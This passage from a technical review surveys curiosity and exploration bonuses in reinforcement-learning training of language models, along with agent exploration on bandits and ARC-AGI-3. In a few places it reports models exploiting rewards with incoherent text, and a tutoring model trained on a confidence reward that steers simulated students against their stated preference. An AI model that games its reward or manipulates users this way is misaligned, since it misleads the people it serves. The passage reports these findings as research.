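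GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so even a bonus of at most 0.01 can matter next to a reward of 1. If 4 of 8 rollouts are correct, the bonus can change an advantage by only about 0.02. If all 8 are correct, the bonus is the only difference between their rewards. When seven of them use the same approach and the eighth uses a new one, GRPO's usual formula gives the new one an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, just as if only the new one had been correct. Tuyls and colleagues left out the bonus when all the rollouts were wrong, because including it hurt performance. With these settings, RepExp probably works mainly by preserving variety on problems the model already solves, which would also explain why its gains appear at large k.

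Tuyls and colleagues argue that RepExp goes beyond sharpening. They sampled one answer per MATH problem from each model and calculated how probable it was under the starting model. GRPO's answers were more probable than the starting model's own, and RepExp's were less probable. This shows RepExp's answers were unusual, but not that they used new skills, because the comparison included wrong answers and odd wording also makes an answer improbable.

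### Counting answers and reasoning steps

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, give a reason to add a bonus even on problems a model has never solved. They compared all the rollouts from a GRPO run with the same number of answers from the base model before GRPO training. The GRPO run solved training problems faster at first but solved fewer in total than the base model. It also gave fewer distinct final answers to problems it had never solved, even though those problems produce no learning signal. The loss of variety had spread from solved problems to unsolved ones, where the model most needed to try different answers.

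Song and colleagues address this by counting final answers, which is feasible because the base model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average. The bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that final answer to the problem. This bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not reliably improve test scores. Song and colleagues suggest that it rewards repeating wrong answers too many times. A game-playing agent may need several visits to learn a situation's value, but one check is enough to show that a numerical answer is wrong.

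They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for the first three occurrences of an answer, zero at the fourth and negative afterwards. On the easier training set, the best constant was 1, so the bonus was never positive and only penalised repetition. Another version ignored past batches and penalised an answer for matching others in the same group. Rewarding answers that were unique in the group brought no meaningful improvement.

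The table shows pass@1 and pass@32 at the end of training, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and three random seeds.

| Model and training problems | GRPO | Count bonus minus a constant | Penalty for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 21.5%, 39.5% | 22.8%, 41.7% | 23.8%, 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DAPO | 19.6%, 36.2% | 24.2%, 39.3% | 22.7%, 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 38.1%, 59.3% | 39.1%, 57.8% | 38.2%, 61.0% |
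| Qwen2.5 7B, DAPO | 39.9%, 58.0% | 41.9%, 58.9% | 41.2%, 59.4% |

Both methods improved pass@1 in all four cases, and the penalty for duplicates also improved pass@32 in all four. However, GRPO had reached a pass@32 of 46.5% to 63.4% earlier in training, higher in every case than either method's final score. This comparison favors GRPO because its best point was chosen in hindsight, but stopping early may preserve more pass@32 than a bonus does.

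Song and colleagues also trained the Llama model on 996 problems that it had failed in all 512 attempts. Their methods solved more of these problems during training than GRPO did, but none of the methods meaningfully improved test scores. This may be because a model that avoids its previous answers can reach the right number by elimination, without learning how to solve the problem.

Counting lines of reasoning is harder, because a model almost never writes the same one twice. Dai and colleagues converted each answer to a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted the answers in each cell. Most answers fell into the same few cells or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished between them. RepExp uses similar information but doesn't sort it into cells. It also subtracts the average, which may help it pick up small differences.

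*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the counts with imaginary coin flips. Each time the model reaches a point in its reasoning, the paper's method, MERCI, flips a coin worth +1 or −1 and trains a second network to predict the result. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of the flips it has seen at that point. After one flip, the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After two, the average is +1, 0 or −1, and its square is 1/2 on average. In general, the expected square after n flips is 1/n, so squaring the network's output gives an estimate of 1/n. MERCI uses 20 coins at a time to reduce the noise. Similar points share an estimate because the network responds to them similarly.

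The second network is a full copy of the starting language model with a small addition. MERCI drops low and isolated token estimates, then combines the rest into one bonus for the answer. In mathematics, it also ignores Python code, which the model cannot run. The bonus can change an answer's advantage by only a limited fraction, so it can't turn the penalty for a wrong answer into a reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested MERCI on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 42.2% when they added it to GRPO, and from 42.2% to 44.9% when they added it to DAPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained with GRPO and MERCI solved three more of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one more AIME 2024 problem than with GRPO alone, while average pass@k on the other four benchmarks hardly changed.

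They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries. Before this training, the model had a pass@16 of 94.6% on Spider, a test set it had not trained on. GRPO lowered this to 82.9% and GRPO with MERCI lowered it to 85.6%, so the bonus prevented less than a quarter of the loss.

### Surprise, disagreement and prediction error

*CDE* uses bonuses that don't depend on counts. The first rewards surprise, measured as the average of −ln p over the tokens in an answer, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If every token had a probability of 90%, the surprise is about 0.11, and at 50% it is about 0.69. The model already calculates these probabilities, so the bonus needs no other network.

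A model could easily exploit a bonus for surprise by writing incoherent text, which, as Yang and colleagues note in their survey, also raises a novelty score based on improbable tokens. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward's size and reduce its weight during training. Their method gives the most credit to surprising correct answers and the largest penalty to confident wrong ones.

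With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%, compared with GRPO. The gain depended heavily on when the bonus ended:

| Weight of the bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Steady decline | 48.7% |
| Gradual decline along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| High at first, then an abrupt drop | 50.6% |

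A permanent bonus did not help on average. Dai and colleagues compared the schedules on the same benchmarks they used for the main result, so the best schedule's advantage may be partly luck.

The bonus also affected how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Under plain GRPO, the model at first assigned higher probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, but this difference disappeared during training. The difference remained when the bonus was added.

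The second bonus in *CDE* uses the critic, PPO's network for predicting rewards. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs and trained each on a different random part of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of the outputs' predictions, which tends to be large where the critic has had little training data. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the bonus estimates the same quantity as a count-based bonus. In their experiment, it fell steadily during training, as a count-based bonus would. Average accuracy was 46.5% with plain PPO and 48.6% with 16 outputs. Four outputs did almost as well, and two made practically no difference.

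*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adapts random network distillation to language models. Its method, IMAGINE, uses two tiny networks, separate from the language model, that take complete answers as input instead of game screens. It scores only complete answers because scoring every partial answer would be slow and would train the networks mostly on short beginnings.

IMAGINE gives the bonus only to wrong answers and adds it after GRPO has calculated the advantages. If 1 of 5 rollouts is correct, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. At the start of training, the bonus for the most novel wrong answer can be as high as +0.5, enough to cancel its penalty. The bonus shrinks as training continues.

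Most of the experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On Countdown puzzles with four numbers, average accuracy over five runs rose from 38.7% with GRPO to 47.4% with IMAGINE. On GSM8K it rose from 80.8% to 82.5%. The 22% improvement that Gao and colleagues report on AIME 2024 is relative. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, which is two more problems out of 30.

### When every rollout is wrong

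A curiosity bonus would be most useful when every rollout in a group fails, because the model then learns nothing from GRPO. The table compares how the bonuses measure novelty and what they do in that case.

| Method | Source of the novelty score | Separate network | Bonus when every rollout is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepExp | The starting model's hidden states | No | No |
| Outcome-based exploration | Counts of final answers | No | Yes |
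| MERCI | Hidden states in a second copy of the model | Yes, as large as the model | No |
| CDE, surprise | The model's own token probabilities | No | Only if wrong answers have a negative reward |
| CDE, disagreement | Several predictions of the reward | PPO's critic, which PPO trains anyway | Usually |
| IMAGINE | Prediction error on complete answers | Yes, two tiny ones | Yes |

MERCI has no effect when the existing advantage is zero, because it limits the bonus to a fraction of that advantage. The task reward limits the surprise bonus in a similar way, so a wrong answer can get a bonus if its reward is −1 but not if its reward is 0. PPO does not compare rollouts with each other, so a failed answer usually still has a nonzero advantage, which the disagreement bonus can change.

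Outcome-based exploration can reward or penalize an answer, depending on how often it has appeared. In Song and colleagues' settings for Qwen on the DAPO problems, a wrong answer gets +0.1 the first time it appears, and one that has appeared 16 times gets −0.05. IMAGINE only adds to the advantage, so when every rollout is wrong, it makes them all more likely, especially the most novel ones.

Only RepExp and MERCI measure novelty with a pretrained model's hidden states, although the surprise bonus also draws on what the model learned in pretraining. IMAGINE's networks start with random weights and have almost no capacity to represent an argument's meaning, yet IMAGINE also improved on GRPO. Its networks may be detecting differences in wording, or the model may benefit only because IMAGINE weakens the penalty on wrong answers. Giving wrong answers a random bonus of the same average size would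 help distinguish these explanations.

### How strong the evidence is

The table lists each method's gain over the strongest baseline with comparable results. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over several mathematics benchmarks unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Baseline | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepExp | 7 billion | GRPO | Slightly lower | GRPO's pass@256 in 19 to 80 attempts |
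| Count bonus minus a constant | 7 and 8 billion | GRPO | +1.0 to +4.6 | −1.5 to +3.1 (pass@32) |
| MERCI | 7 billion | DAPO | +2.7 | +2.1 (8 to 256 attempts) |
| CDE, surprise | 4 billion | GRPO | +2.4 | +3.4 (pass@16) |
| CDE, disagreement | 4 billion | PPO | +2.1 | +4.2 (pass@16) |
| IMAGINE | 3 billion | DAPO | +2.3 (Countdown) | no comparable result |

All the bonuses except RepExp improved single-attempt accuracy, usually by a few points, so their benefits aren't limited to cases with many attempts, where variety alone can help. RepExp has the clearest benefit with many attempts.

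Most of the baselines were weak. Plain GRPO lacks clip-higher and DAPO's filter for groups that are all right or all wrong, both of which help without rewarding novelty. The Countdown results show how much this matters:

| Training method | Accuracy on Countdown with four numbers |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.7% |
| GRPO with IMAGINE | 47.4% |
| DAPO | 46.9% |
| DAPO with IMAGINE | 49.2% |

DAPO alone did almost as well as GRPO with IMAGINE. Adding IMAGINE to DAPO gained another 2.3 points, which is less than the standard deviation between GRPO runs on this task (4.5 points). MERCI's gain, by contrast, was larger over DAPO than over GRPO.

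These models all had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models might benefit more, because RepExp's advantage in selecting answers grew with model strength. But that experiment involved no training, so it is only indirect evidence.

Each of these results comes from the team that designed the method. Yang and colleagues, who surveyed several of these bonuses in 2026, found no study comparing them on a shared benchmark. The teams used different models, training problems and numbers of attempts, so the gains in the table do not show which bonus is best.

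### Published large-scale recipes

The best-known published recipes for training reasoning models do without curiosity bonuses. Three of the four below do make other changes that help exploration.

| Recipe | Curiosity bonus | Clipping | Other help for exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No | Standard form | None |
| DAPO | No | Higher upper limit | Filters out groups that are all right or all wrong |
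| ProRL | No | Higher upper limit | High temperature, periodic replacement of the reference copy |
| Ring-Zero | No | Lets the model keep learning from rare tokens | An extra reward for reasoning habits, for the smaller model only |

R1-Zero, DAPO and ProRL do not use an entropy bonus either. Yang and colleagues cite strong results both with and without one, and conclude that how much it matters depends on the setting.

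Tang and colleagues conclude from Ring-Zero that scaling to a trillion parameters did not require complex engineering or human-designed rules. They got their results without a curiosity bonus, but a bonus might have improved those results or reduced the number of rollouts. The experiments with bonuses can't settle this, because the largest model tested in them had less than a hundredth as many parameters. The companies with the strongest closed models don't publish their full training recipes, so outsiders don't know whether those models were trained with a curiosity bonus.

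## Exploration carried out by the model during a task

A curiosity bonus changes which rollouts training reinforces. A model can also explore within a single rollout by trying an approach, checking the result and going back if it fails. If the model has access to tools or people, it can run a test, open a file or ask a question.

If each attempt at a puzzle has a 5% chance of being right and the model can recognise a correct solution, a rollout with 20 independent attempts succeeds 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20), compared with 5% for a rollout with one attempt. When a rollout succeeds, GRPO reinforces the search along with the solution, without any reward for novelty.

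When a model searches by reasoning alone, it can only work out what follows from information it already has. To find out anything else, such as what an unlabelled button does, it has to act.

### Habits a base model brings to training

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on the number puzzle Countdown. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

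In their answers before training, Qwen models checked intermediate results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama models did. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked, and training can't reinforce backtracking in a model that never does it.

Comparing two models cannot prove that these habits caused the gap, because the models differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the habits directly. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the small Llama model on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in a requested style.

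| What Llama saw first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Solutions that include backtracking | Similar to Qwen or better |
| All four habits, but only wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Empty reasoning, or filler of the same length | About 30–35% |

Training Llama on wrong answers worked as well as training it on right ones, so it must have learned a way of searching rather than a stock of solutions. Making the answers longer with filler alone did not help. During reinforcement learning, the model that had been trained on examples of all four habits checked its work and backtracked more, but set fewer subgoals and worked backwards less.

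A second experiment used less specialised text. The team had a larger Qwen model rewrite mathematical web pages as questions, thoughts and answers, then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had. It improved little when the training text came instead from pages with few of the four habits, even though the same Qwen model had rewritten them in the same format.

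This is good evidence that search habits can determine how much a small model gains from reinforcement learning. But it comes from one puzzle, Countdown, which suits this kind of search unusually well because a player can check any combination of numbers immediately.

### Greedy choices in small models

A bandit problem is a simple test of exploration through action. The player faces several buttons, each with its own unknown average reward, and has a fixed number of presses. Trying a new button may waste a press or reveal the best button.

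A standard solution, upper confidence bound (UCB), presses the button with the highest score:

score = average reward so far + c × √(ln t / N)

Here t is the number of presses so far, N is the number of times the player has pressed this button, and c sets how much the player explores. The second term works like a count-based curiosity bonus, except that it guides the player's choices during the game instead of adding to the reward in training. An untried button has an infinite score, so a player using UCB presses every button once before repeating any.

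In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on a task that allowed 50 button presses. With 10 buttons to choose from, the smallest model tried 4 on average and the larger two tried 6.5. The models tried almost no new buttons after the tenth press. When they did not write out their reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the buttons. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, because the models settled on the best of the few buttons they had tried.

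The smallest model also had a frequency bias. When its history showed one button pressed over and over, it chose that button 96% of the time, even if the reward was low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy.

The largest model still acted greedily when it knew a good strategy. The researchers asked it to write out the UCB calculation before each press, and 87% of its calculations identified the right button. Even after a correct calculation, 64% of its presses were on the best button it had already tried, and only about 24% were on the button it had calculated to be right.

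Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards led the smallest model to try about 12 percentage points more of the buttons and lowered its regret, the reward lost compared with always pressing the best button. The model still explored less well than UCB. The same training raised its average result at noughts and crosses against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win.

Adding a reward of 1 for each untried button, the simplest form of curiosity bonus, raised the share of buttons the trained model tried from 50% to 70% and lowered regret further. Making the model try every button at the start also produced large gains, so the models could use the information well once they had it. Fine-tuning the smallest model on games played by UCB brought its regret close to UCB's, so a small model can learn to explore a bandit properly from examples, even if ordinary pretraining and task rewards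 don't teach it to.

### Larger models and unfamiliar games

Larger models made similar mistakes at first. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested models up to GPT-5 on three search problems with deliberate traps. In one, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many moderate peaks and a single tall, narrow one. The researchers compared the models with programs a few lines long. The program for the hidden curve spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found. The table shows the best score found with 48 queries, as a share of the maximum.

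| Problem | GPT-5 | Simple program |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point of a hidden curve | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Best node in a branching tree | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Settings that satisfy hidden conditions | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The models often committed to an early peak or branch. Splitting the same number of queries among separate runs improved their results, although JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that this can't beat the best possible single run. The test ran GPT-5 without its extended reasoning mode, so its scores probably understate what it could do.

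Results on ARC-AGI-3 changed much more during 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games are new, and the organisers keep some of them hidden, so a model can't recall the rules.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the pretrained prior could mislead models. The models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, then wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. Claude Opus 4.7 also cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what a click did. The theory happened to work on that level but failed on the next.

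Scores then rose quickly:

| Month in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with only its own notes as memory | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November. Smaller models remained far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 2.82% in October.

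Part of the final rise came from better memory, which helps a model use what it found while exploring. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard test lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while OpenAI's features also preserve its hidden reasoning between turns. These features raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the same reasoning setting.

With those features, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept compact notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate test with a programming environment, it wrote a program for one maze game that checked its predictions against what happened. An agent that pursued novelty for its own sake would probably have needed more actions than people do.

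It's unclear how well this skill generalizes. When Opus 5 set its record, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported a dispute over whether the gain came from better general reasoning or from training on similar puzzles. On Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Greg Kamradt, one of ARC-AGI-3's creators, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse. Anthropic has not explained the gain, so outsiders can't tell whether Opus 5's training rewarded exploration directly.

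### Learning how a particular world works

Better reasoning can make exploration more efficient, but it can't supply facts the model can't infer. In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in text adventure games. A language model can judge which moves sound sensible, but it doesn't know what each move will do in a particular game. They call this the "prior–dynamics mismatch".

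PriorZero pairs a language model with a world model, a second network that learns from play to predict the results of moves and the rewards that will follow. Before each move, the system searches through possible futures. For the first move of the search, it mixes the two networks' preferences:

preference = ½ × world model's probability + ½ × language model's probability

After that, it relies on the world model alone. In one game, the agent kept walking north into a closet and back out. The world model still favoured north, while the language model gave most of its probability to west, which led back to the hallway. If the language model gave west 80% and the world model gave it 20%, an equal mixture would give it 50%, enough for the search to examine it seriously.

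Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with the same kind of system without a language model. PriorZero reached high scores much sooner in two of four games and finished with higher scores in the other two. A frozen language model, which could not learn from the game, helped early on but later limited the system, even in the simplest game. Training the language model from the start also failed because the world model's estimates were still mostly noise, and performance collapsed in the long dungeon game Zork I.

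Zork I is an imperfect test of missing knowledge. It came out in 1980 and walkthroughs are easy to find online, so the language model's pretraining data may include some. BabyAI, the team's other test, avoids this problem by generating its rooms at random, so pretraining data can't reveal where the objects are. PriorZero's average score on BabyAI was 0.82, against 0.79 without the language model. The difference was largest on instructions with several parts. On one such level, PriorZero scored 0.96, while the system without the language model learned nothing useful.

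The prior therefore helped the agent decide where to look and how to break up a task. The agent still had to get the position of the ball and the consequences of each move from the game.

### Learning about a particular user

A user's preferences can also be impossible to infer in advance. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to teach simulated students, each of whom preferred either stories or hands-on activities. If the two preferences are equally common, even a model that knows this will guess a new student's preference correctly only half the time. Sampling more lessons won't improve the guess, but the model might learn the preference by asking the student one question.

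The researchers used another language model to guess the student's preference after every turn. They then rewarded the teacher for improving the guess:

curiosity reward = probability of the true preference after the turn − probability before the turn

If the probability goes from 50% to 70%, then to 90%, and stays there, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The total is always the final probability minus the first one, so the teacher can't get more reward just by making the conversation longer.

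With this reward, the teacher learned to ask about the student's preference in its first turn, while a teacher trained only on the overall quality of the conversation did not. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred teachers trained with three kinds of curiosity reward over that baseline.

| Curiosity reward | Better personalised | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in probability | 75% | 40% |
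| Increase in log probability | 74% | 58% |
| Probability itself, paid every turn | 63% | 41% |

The teacher kept receiving the last reward after it had identified the preference, and this made conversations longer. A reward for confidence, whether or not the guess was right, led the teacher to push students towards hands-on activities even when they had asked for stories. This made the guess more confident but wrong. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior".

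According to a cited theorem, rewards for improvement, like the first two in the table, don't change which behaviour is best in the long run. In a conversation that ends, this holds only if the credit for knowledge returns to zero at the end. With this reward, the teacher kept the credit and so gained from knowing the student's preference whether or not the lesson used it.

The baseline failed because its reward did not depend on which kind of lesson the student preferred, so finding out did not increase that reward. The experiment shows that a curiosity reward can teach a model to ask, but a final reward that depended on the student's preference might have done the same.

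### Telling a habit from information-seeking

A model that always asks a question first may have learned a routine, or it may ask because the answer would help. Information-seeking in the second sense should follow the value of the information:

value of looking = expected reward after looking − expected reward from acting now − cost of looking

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with a prize in one of several boxes. The model can guess a box at once or check one first, but each check multiplies the final reward by a factor γ. With two boxes, a single check reveals where the prize is, so checking is worth γ and guessing is worth p, the probability that the prize is in the likelier box. The model should therefore check when γ is greater than p. If p is 0.7, it should check when γ is 0.9 and guess when γ is 0.5. The experiment applied the same rule to three boxes,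 where it is only approximately right because an unsuccessful check leaves two possibilities.

Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, followed this rule in 94% of games when it had the probabilities and could reason at length, but in 23% without the probabilities. It could therefore weigh the value of information, but it needed a measure of its uncertainty to do so.

In a second task, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or run its code on a guess and see whether it worked. File names gave hints about the format, and the penalties for testing and for running code varied. After training with GRPO, the model always tested before running any code, even when the penalty for running code was low. Ding and colleagues then trained another copy that also received estimated probabilities for each format. This copy adjusted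 to the penalties and sometimes ran code first. Its average reward was only slightly higher (0.268 against 0.259), so the reward alone would barely have distinguished a fixed habit from good judgement.

Other agents explore too little or too much for what they still need to find out. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found narrow, repetitive behaviour in agents trained only on task success, and improved it by adding practice rollouts with a separate reward for discovering important places and objects. *Learning to Explore* (2026) describes agents that explore too much, even in situations they already understand.

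To separate a habit from information-seeking, researchers can change the value of the information and leave the rest of the task alone:

| Change to the task | Fixed habit | Information-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Looking becomes more expensive | Looks as often as before | Looks less often |
| The model already has the answer | Looks anyway | Acts at once |
| Every possible answer calls for the same action | Looks anyway | Acts at once |
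| A detour earns nothing but shows where the reward is | Takes it only if it resembles detours that paid off in training | Takes it if there is enough time left to benefit |

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) gives an example of a detour to gather information. A visitor looking for an office can try one door after another, or first walk to the building directory. The directory is never on the shortest route to the office, so an agent that only takes routes that might be the shortest will never visit it.

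The penalties for exploring and the levels of uncertainty in these tests should also differ from those in training, since a model could learn a separate routine for each situation it has practised. Astra's low action counts on ARC-AGI-3 rule out constant, indiscriminate exploration, but the benchmark counts every action equally, so it can't show whether Astra would explore less if exploring carried a larger penalty.

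## The argument that a capable pretrained model makes curiosity bonuses unnecessary

R1-Zero and Ring-Zero learned to solve competition mathematics without a curiosity bonus. One explanation is that pretraining had already done the bonus's job. As an argument against bonuses in general, it has four premises:

1. A curiosity bonus exists to make the agent sample rewarded behaviour.
2. A capable pretrained model already samples rewarded behaviour.
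3. Training does not destroy this ability before the model has used it.
4. The tasks that matter stay within the model's coverage.

If all four are true, a bonus has nothing left to do.

### The case for relying on the prior

Much of the reasoning behind this argument comes from *The Second Half* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Shunyu Yao about why reinforcement learning had begun to work across many tasks. Yao divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment in which the agent acts, and the priors, or what the agent brings to training. Researchers long worked mostly on the algorithm, developing methods such as PPO, but Yao argues that the priors matter more. The recipe that worked combined pretraining on a vast amount of language, more data and computing power, and models that reason as well as act. A curiosity bonus changes the training signal but not the priors,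 so if Yao is right, it improves a less important part.

Gwern (2023), in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, goes further and asks whether an artificial agent needs to be curious at all. Gwern treats curiosity as a skill that an agent learns only if it increases reward. A kitten has to learn to hunt by playing because it can't copy an adult cat's brain, but a neural network can start from a trained network's weights, practise in simulation or pool its experience with thousands of copies of itself. The same text appears as a comment under Nate Soares's post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023).

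A network can also learn offline, from data that others have already collected. Gwern suggests that people have made so many mistakes and tried so many pointless things, including "idiotic stunts" on video, that a network trained on the records may not have to explore much for itself. Gwern also lists several alternatives in case this data isn't enough.

One of these alternatives, posterior sampling, is itself a deliberate form of exploration. The agent picks a hypothesis about the world at random, weighted by plausibility, and acts on it until it succeeds or fails. Suppose an agent on Salimans and Chen's 20-point cliff has 100 complete plans, one of which is right, and drops each plan that fails. It needs at most 100 attempts, or 2,000 steps, compared with about a million for random play. This agent explores actively without any reward for novelty. So even if agents can do without a curiosity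 bonus, they may still need some form of active exploration.

### What a bonus does besides finding a first success

Montezuma's Revenge broadly fits the claim that the purpose of a curiosity bonus is to get agents to sample rewarded behaviour, although agents in that game needed the bonus to reach later rewards, not the first one.

Researchers also use novelty in language models for purposes other than finding a first success. In training, RepExp probably works mainly by preserving variety on problems the model already solves. SpannerSampling uses novelty to choose which answers to check. The surprise bonus in CDE helped keep the model's confidence in line with its accuracy. A pretrained model that often succeeds by chance doesn't need help finding a first success, but it could still benefit from any of these uses.

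### Finding a success before it becomes too rare

Whether a model "already samples" good answers depends on how many answers the training run draws. For example, a run that goes through its problems 10 times, with 16 rollouts per problem each time, makes 160 attempts at each problem.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 160 attempts |
|---|---|
| 2% | 96% |
| 1% | 80% |
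| 0.1% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 1.6% |

Passive exploration is therefore enough when the model's success rate on a problem is 2%. But at 0.01%, the model will probably learn nothing from the problem directly, although practice on easier problems may raise its chances of solving it.

Training can also lower them. Song and colleagues found that the loss of variety spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones, and Zhou and Li found that models almost stop starting some solutions they can still complete. Suppose the chance of solving a problem starts at p and falls by 10% with each pass through the training set. However long training continues, the expected number of successes is

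16 × p × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 160 × p

This is the same number as in 10 passes with no decline. If p is 0.1%, the model has an 85% chance of never finding a correct answer, even with unlimited training, whereas without the decline it would eventually find one.

So training can destroy the ability before the model uses it, and plain GRPO sometimes does this on hard problems. A curiosity bonus is one possible remedy, but clip-higher and the methods of Chen and colleagues also help, without rewarding novelty.

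### Pretraining as a trap

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari et al., 2025) argues that the pretrained prior can itself hinder exploration. The paper calls most internet text passive data, because it records the results of people's thinking and often leaves out the steps. A model can learn to predict such text from surface patterns. Given examples such as 5+3=8 and 2+1=3, it might learn where the plus signs go without learning to add.

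They suspect that this leaves language models in a "local minimum", where small changes to their reasoning make it worse even though a very different way of reasoning would be better. This is a problem for Gwern's suggestion that human records may suffice, since a record of what people did may not show how they worked out what to do.

Han and colleagues draw their main evidence from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it began reinforcement learning, and AlphaZero, which used no human games, surpassed it. The two programs also differed in other ways, so Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board. One agent learned from reward alone. The others first learned to imitate games by the top 100 players, and some of these then trained with reinforcement learning and a penalty for drifting from the imitation model.

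| Opponent | Win rate of the agent trained on reward alone |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.1 | 66% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.5 | 92% |

Learning from experts didn't guarantee the best play, but the result depended heavily on the penalty. The formula for the coverage coefficient shows how a penalty can hold a model back. If a base model finds a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, the optimal policy gives that answer 96% of the time with a penalty of 0.1, but only 0.7% of the time with a penalty of 0.5. These numbers don't carry over directly to Go, where a game has many moves and a different reward.

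Han and colleagues accept that the agents could eventually converge on the same policy with unlimited training and no penalty, but argue that language models generally need the penalty because without it they drift into meaningless text that still earns reward. That risk is greatest when a second network scores the answers. A program that compares a final number with the known answer is harder to exploit. ProRL loosened the penalty by periodically replacing the reference copy of the model.

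Han and colleagues also tested a Qwen language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It had to choose which of four vectors was at right angles to a given one.

| Training | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 88% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 94% | 93% |
| Worked questions with bare answers, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 80% |

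The model trained on answers without reasoning stopped reasoning before it answered, so reinforcement learning had no intermediate steps to improve. This shows that a bad stage of training can limit later exploration. However, the most accurate model had also gone through ordinary pretraining, so the test doesn't show that pretraining itself limits exploration. Training on examples can also help exploration, as when Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model learned from examples how to backtrack.

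Han and colleagues do not think researchers can simply skip pretraining, because a language model has about 40,000 tokens to choose from and random text almost never solves a task. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols, then gradually increasing the vocabulary and the difficulty. If only one three-symbol answer is right, random guessing finds it on average once in 8,000 attempts with 20 symbols, and once in 64 trillion with 40,000. They would therefore address a restrictive prior by learning a different one from rewards. They didn't test whether a curiosity bonus would help a pretrained model explore beyond its existing prior.

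### Mathematics that nobody had written down

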